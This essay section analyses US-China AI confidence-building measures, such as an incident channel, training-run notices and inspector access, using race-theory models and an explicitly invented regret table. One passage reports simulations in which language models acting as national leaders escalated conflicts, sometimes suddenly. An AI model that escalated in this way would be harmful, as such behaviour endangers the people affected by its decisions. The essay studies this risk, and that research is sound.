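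Supporters answer that slow communication was a real danger before 1963. Lawfare, arguing for an AI incidents hotline, recalls that the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to send messages home by telegraph and could only pray that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office. The United States and China can already send messages quickly. Their difficulty has been getting someone to answer, which a faster line would not solve.

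Some sceptics worry more about what an alert would mean. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could misread a technical failure as an attack. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says much the same things are missing (contact points, categories of incident and emergency procedures) but is more hopeful. Sun thinks the mechanism can start without strategic trust, as long as both countries admit they are vulnerable. That was true of the hotline in 1963, but it is less true of reports that neither side can verify, because they are useful only if the recipient trusts them at least a little.

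Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the channel easily achievable but questions whether it will be used effectively. He also told Lim and Kok that the plan left out private companies. The Hugging Face case suggests this is the most practical objection, because without the companies a duty officer may have nothing to send. Godek and Elmgren's subgroups would include industry representatives, but taking part in meetings would not in itself oblige companies to alert the government immediately when an incident occurs.

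Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even these. Such exchanges would at least show whether the offices at both ends can understand each other. Harjani expects little effect on the race itself, since companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. American officials do not claim otherwise, and Bessent promoted the channel in the same month that he called for American laboratories to keep their lead.

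## How candidate AI measures perform under different race structures

The US-China incident channel requires less of the two governments than most other AI proposals would, which probably makes it easier to maintain. But a government also needs to know what it gives up by stopping there, so it helps to compare the channel with three more demanding measures: conduct rules for autonomous military systems, prior notice of large training runs or deployments, and outside access to the sites where developers build and run their models. Governments have tended to maintain measures that protected themselves and drop those that mainly helped a rival. Whether an AI measure protects the state that carries it out depends partly on the race structure.

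### Four measures in four races

| Measure | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Gain: a rival is less likely to misread an accident. Cost: a few technical facts | Same gain, plus some reassurance. Same cost | Largest gain, since an accident could start a fight. Cost: it is harder to seem out of reach | Same gain. Cost: a warning may reveal a lead |
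| Conduct rules for autonomous systems | Gain: fewer collisions. Cost: restraint that a rival may exploit | Gain: fewer collisions. Cost: very little | Gain: fewer collisions. Cost: a way of intimidating the rival | Little gain or cost, unless the rules touch the research race |
| Notice of training runs or deployments | Gain: earlier sight of cheating, if the game repeats. Cost: dates and scale | Gain: evidence that nobody is sprinting. Same cost | Gain: less guesswork. Cost: the rival may read a notice as a dare | Little gain. Cost: the rival learns when to hurry |
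| Outside access to sites | Gain: cheating is harder to hide. Cost: methods and locations | Largest gain: good evidence of restraint. Same cost | Gain: bluffing is harder. Cost: knowledge useful for sabotage | Little gain. Cost: the secrets that could decide the race |

The results in the first column depend heavily on whether the game repeats. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's. Suppose the weight is 1 and both states stand at 10. If one pauses while the other goes on to 14, the first state's security falls to −4 and the second's rises to +4. If both race to 14, each is back at 0, and AI has become more dangerous for both. Racing always raises a state's own security in this formula, partly because the formula omits the danger of losing control of AI. A state that plays only once would therefore race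 whatever it learned about its rival from a notice or a site visit, while one that expects many rounds can use the same information to catch cheating and respond to it.

The incident channel's performance varies least across race structures, because an accident that looks like an attack is dangerous in any race. A state that is ahead would probably keep reporting accidents that its rival is bound to notice, such as an intrusion into the rival's networks, and keep quiet about those inside its own laboratories. A state that is behind has much the same incentives, but would also be embarrassed to reveal poor engineering. The channel is least dependable in chicken, where it is most valuable, because in a crisis a government can gain by seeming unreachable and may even find a frightening accident useful for a few days.

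Chicken is also the hardest case for conduct rules. A drone programmed never to give way is a more convincing threat than any captain, provided the rival knows about the programming. A rule that drones must give way removes that advantage. The state with better drones may see no need for the rule, and the state with worse ones may regard harassment as its cheapest response. A navy might also doubt its own drones in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Those models are old, and drone-steering software differs from language models, but a later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the problem.

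Prior notice of a training run can correct a rival's false belief that the other side is secretly speeding up. This differs from notice of a missile launch, which explains an event that might otherwise cause alarm, because a rival can see hardly any of a training run. Correcting that false belief helps a good deal in an assurance game, where each side holds back only while it expects the other to. In a winner-take-all race, the rival would mainly use the notice to decide when to speed up and when to spy. Announcing a deployment gives away less than announcing a training run, since the public will see the new model within days anyway. A state far ahead might willingly announce its runs to discourage its rival. A state with a narrow lead would probably stop announcing them, and a state that is behind might exaggerate.

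Site access could do the most good and the most harm. Inspectors who spend weeks at a data centre learn how it gets its power and cooling, who guards it and perhaps how its engineers work. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance. Under such an arrangement, what inspectors learned would help saboteurs, much as Soviet officials expected American overflights to help American bombers. The leader has the most to lose from visits and so would probably end them first. A state that is behind would like to see its rival's sites but might not want to show how weak its own are. In a crisis, either state would be tempted to refuse inspectors entry.

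### When knowing more makes a race worse

Notices and site visits both show each side how far the other has got, which may not make a race safer. In the simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), this information often makes the race more dangerous.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster.

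When every team knows every capability, the danger depends on the capability gap between the top two teams. The leader cuts its safety just enough that it isn't worthwhile for the second team to overtake by cutting its own further. The leader's safety level then equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and disaster follows 70 per cent of the time. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

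A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. A capable team expects to win and can afford precautions, so a reckless winner emerges only if all the teams happen to be weak. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, sees an even contest and has less reason to gamble. The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
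|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The first row shows the commonly cited result that more knowledge means more danger. In the second row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less relative to risk-taking, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves. Real rivals usually know something about their own progress, so the comparison between the last two columns matters most for AI measures, and either column can be the safer one.

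The warning against openness also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it. In their model of two states, luck plays a part, and a number they call decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a small lead counts:

probability that state 1 wins = e^(*m* × score 1) ÷ (e^(*m* × score 1) + e^(*m* × score 2))

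At *m* = 0, each state has an even chance of winning the race, and as *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model, in which any lead guarantees victory. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. In the plotted case, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. Two states that discover they are close still cut corners, but they gain less by it when a small lead no longer guarantees victory, and states that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. Total ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge in this model, but no treaty could bring it about, because states would have to be unaware of their own capabilities.

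Emery-Xu and colleagues use history to illustrate the effect of large and small gaps. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate knowledge of such a large gap would probably have calmed the Americans. *Sputnik*, also launched in October 1957, accurately showed them a small gap and set off a space race. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979, and no rival raced to match it. These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, since a historian could choose others. The space race also carried little risk of a disaster for both countries.

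In an extension of the model, the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, because both run risky tests along the way. Each state then takes less care than in the basic version. The extension seems to describe AI better, since a company in second place also trains and deploys powerful models.

Falling behind may particularly threaten compliance. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect its title describes. In a separate model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. The main concern is therefore a capable and very hostile laggard, which would also gain the most from seeing its rival's sites.

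None of these models lets competitors respond to each other's conduct over time, so they all leave out the strongest argument for openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms race regardless of how much they can see of each other's progress. If it is high enough, restraint can hold even when they see very little. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint can both persist, but restraint lasts only if hidden progress becomes known soon enough.

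Delay matters because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone reacts. Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed of development and an honest firm limits its development to that pace. A rival that secretly develops at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in a firm could shorten the delay. They study firms that maximise profit but think the results might extend to the United States and China.

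However, not every increase in openness helps. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. When firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, they can keep racing until disaster is certain. But if each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, a small improvement in monitoring can make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, and so neither stops. Monitoring has to become much faster before restraint returns. A government that opened its sites to only one visit a year might therefore make restraint less likely.

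The two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear. Knowing a rival's capability helps a state decide how much to gamble, while knowing whether the rival is keeping a promise lets the state make its own restraint conditional on the rival's. Site visits usually reveal both kinds of information. If it could be designed, a measure that confirmed a pause without revealing the paused model's capability would preserve more of the benefit with less of the danger.

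Even the incident channel reveals something about a laboratory's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own system and can prove it. A warning lets defenders fix the weakness. But advanced projects find such dangers more often, so the warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is well ahead, and the rival may speed up. Advanced laboratories lose more from this and stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings. The warnings still make an accident slightly less likely. But when the reward for reporting rises far enough, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the warnings do more harm than good.

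Ding also proves that warnings reduce the risk of an accident if a laboratory gives them only to avoid an accident that would harm it too. Such a laboratory gives a warning only when the benefit of the fix outweighs the danger from a faster rival. This is a decent argument for keeping the US-China channel voluntary, though the guarantee would not hold for a government that also gave warnings to earn diplomatic credit. A confidential channel works better than a public one in the model, but only because the rival never hears the warning, whereas on a US-China channel the rival is the recipient.

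### A regret table

Comparing the measures requires payoffs for these trade-offs. Nobody has measured any, so the numbers in the next table are invented. The table shows a state's overall result in three of the races, scored from 0 to 10, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Assurance | Chicken | Winner-take-all | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 4 (4) | 3 (3) | 5 (0) | 4 |
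| Incident channel | 5 (3) | 6 (0) | 5 (0) | 3 |
| Site access | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 1 (4) | 4 |

In the assurance game, site access scores 8, the highest of the measures, and the channel scores 5, so the regret of choosing the channel is 3. In chicken, both score 6, the channel because rivals can use it to explain accidents and site access because it makes bluffing harder. In the winner-take-all race, site access scores only 1, because visitors could steal whatever would have won the race.

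The channel has the smallest worst-case regret, and it is the only policy that qualifies if the state also needs at least 5 in every column. But in the assurance game it gains only 1 point over doing nothing, compared with 4 for site access. If the AI race is an assurance game, a government that stopped at the channel would miss three-quarters of the available benefit, and it could not detect that loss from the channel's good compliance record.

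The result is also fragile. If warnings spurred the rival, as in Ding's model, and the channel's score in the winner-take-all race dropped from 5 to 4, no policy would reach 5 in every column. The channel's largest regret would still be 3, the smallest in the table. The same would be true if leaders left calls on the channel unanswered in the game of chicken and its score there fell from 6 to 4.

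With the channel's scores back at their original values, if visits could be made less revealing, the score for site access in the winner-take-all race would rise from 1 to 3. Its largest regret would fall to 2, which is lower than the channel's. Site access would still fail the threshold, because 3 is below 5. A government would therefore open its sites if it worried most about missed opportunities, but not if it worried most about a disastrous outcome.

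A change of that kind is conceivable, because some AI companies already admit outsiders on restricted terms. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation METR unusual access and kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers who trust METR can still learn from the conclusions, but a Chinese official would have to trust an American evaluator's judgement about evidence it cannot show. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

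The winner's advantage can also lie between the table's extremes. Roussel and colleagues treat it as a quantity that runs from none to total and depends on factors such as hostility and how quickly a lead turns into military power. Suppose the assurance column represents no winner's advantage, and site access falls linearly from 8 to 1 as the advantage grows to total. Site access then drops below 5 when the advantage is a little over two-fifths of total. The choice between the channel and site access would depend on whether the actual advantage is above or below that point, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

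The table also omits the prisoner's dilemma. With many rounds, site access would probably do well, for the same reason as in the assurance game. In a single round, both states race regardless of what they have signed, and even the best measure might leave them at 3 or 4. The channel could then have no regret and still fail the threshold, so passing in three columns does not make it structure-robust.

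A government could also combine the policies, starting with the channel and opening its sites later if the race began to look like an assurance game. If that sequence scored 7, 6 and 5, its largest regret would be 1. But the government would have to recognise the game in time, and its rival would have to agree to the visits.

### Where the Cold War analogy may break

The analysis so far assumes that a government can carry out an AI measure roughly as it gave notice of missile launches. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, give three reasons to doubt this: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did.

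The American government learns of a training run or an accident only if the developer reports it, and the developer may give national interests less weight than its market position. Ding's result implies that this problem is worst at the most advanced laboratories, which have the strongest reasons to withhold a dangerous finding. A channel that relied on them to report voluntarily would tend to miss the most important warnings.

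Governments can require companies to report by law, which is simpler when only a few companies can train the largest models. Shoker and colleagues argue that companies can also carry out some measures themselves, including joint safety testing and sharing incident reports. Both approaches help with notice and information about accidents, but they do little for conduct rules for drones, where governments remain in charge and the Cold War analogy is closer.

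The second difficulty is that satellites cannot observe software. Cold War verification relied on physical measurements that both sides' experts could repeat. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do. Researchers are trying to read a model's inner workings directly, but according to Fujimoto and Benz, the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts everywhere to accept.

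This is a serious objection to notice of training runs, because no equivalent of radar would reveal an unannounced run. The largest runs need huge data centres with visible power lines and cooling plant, so satellite images can help confirm that a site exists and roughly how big it is, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle. The objection applies less to the incident channel, since many of the accidents it is meant to cover would leave traces on the recipient's own computers.

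Attribution is a related problem. An American captain who complained about a Soviet destroyer could usually describe the ship and produce a photograph. An intrusion by AI agents is harder to trace because the attacker may have routed it through a third country or used a stolen model, and two governments could spend months disputing who was responsible. In the early 1980s, the annual review of complaints was the most useful part of the naval agreement, but a similar review for AI would work badly if half of each meeting were spent on attribution.

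Warnings about one's own accidents need much less attribution, because the sender identifies itself. This gives the incident channel an advantage over an agreement built on complaints, except when a government does not know whether a model from one of its companies was responsible, which may be common in the first day or two.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI measures than it was for most Cold War measures, because a rival who learns a training method can often use it almost at once, whereas a launch notice does not help a rival build a missile. Shoker and colleagues observe that states resist agreements that demand much transparency about their capabilities. As a partial answer, they point out that safety research is separate from research on making models more capable, so rivals can share their safety work and keep the rest secret. Laboratories already publish some of their safety tests.

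That separation is useful but incomplete. A detailed safety test for some dangerous skill implies that somebody has a model worth testing for it. Ding's example assumes that 70 per cent of projects with a dangerous finding are advanced, against 10 per cent of projects without one. A rival who saw only the finding, with no technical detail, would still learn a lot about who is ahead. The direction of that difference seems right for any danger that grows with capability.

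The pace of change may be the hardest difference between the Cold War and AI competition to design around. The American and Soviet navies met once a year, and their ships hardly changed between meetings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the November METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year. If the best model at one annual review could manage eight-hour tasks, the best at the next could manage tasks of about eighty hours, or two working weeks.

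The trend looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Across that range, horizons grow about eightfold to thirteenfold in a year. The level is much less certain, since one plausible kind of systematic error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Under a rule that requires notice of any model above a fixed horizon, two honest governments could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed the line, and a year later nearly every new model would have crossed it.

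Governments could meet more often. At the same rate of growth, horizons increase by about 80 per cent between quarterly meetings, which is still fast, but the last meeting's conclusions remain mostly usable. Governments could also define their duties by harm instead of capability, as Elmgren and Koh do when they define an incident by the danger to life or property, because such a definition still applies when models improve. Duty officers can also exchange messages between meetings, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make the case for that in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology.

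These replies support the incident channel most. Site access depends on inspectors who know what to look for, and the signs of a dangerous project may change between visits. Evaluators who worked at a site all year could keep up, but they would also see far more of its secrets, giving the leading state more reason to expel them.
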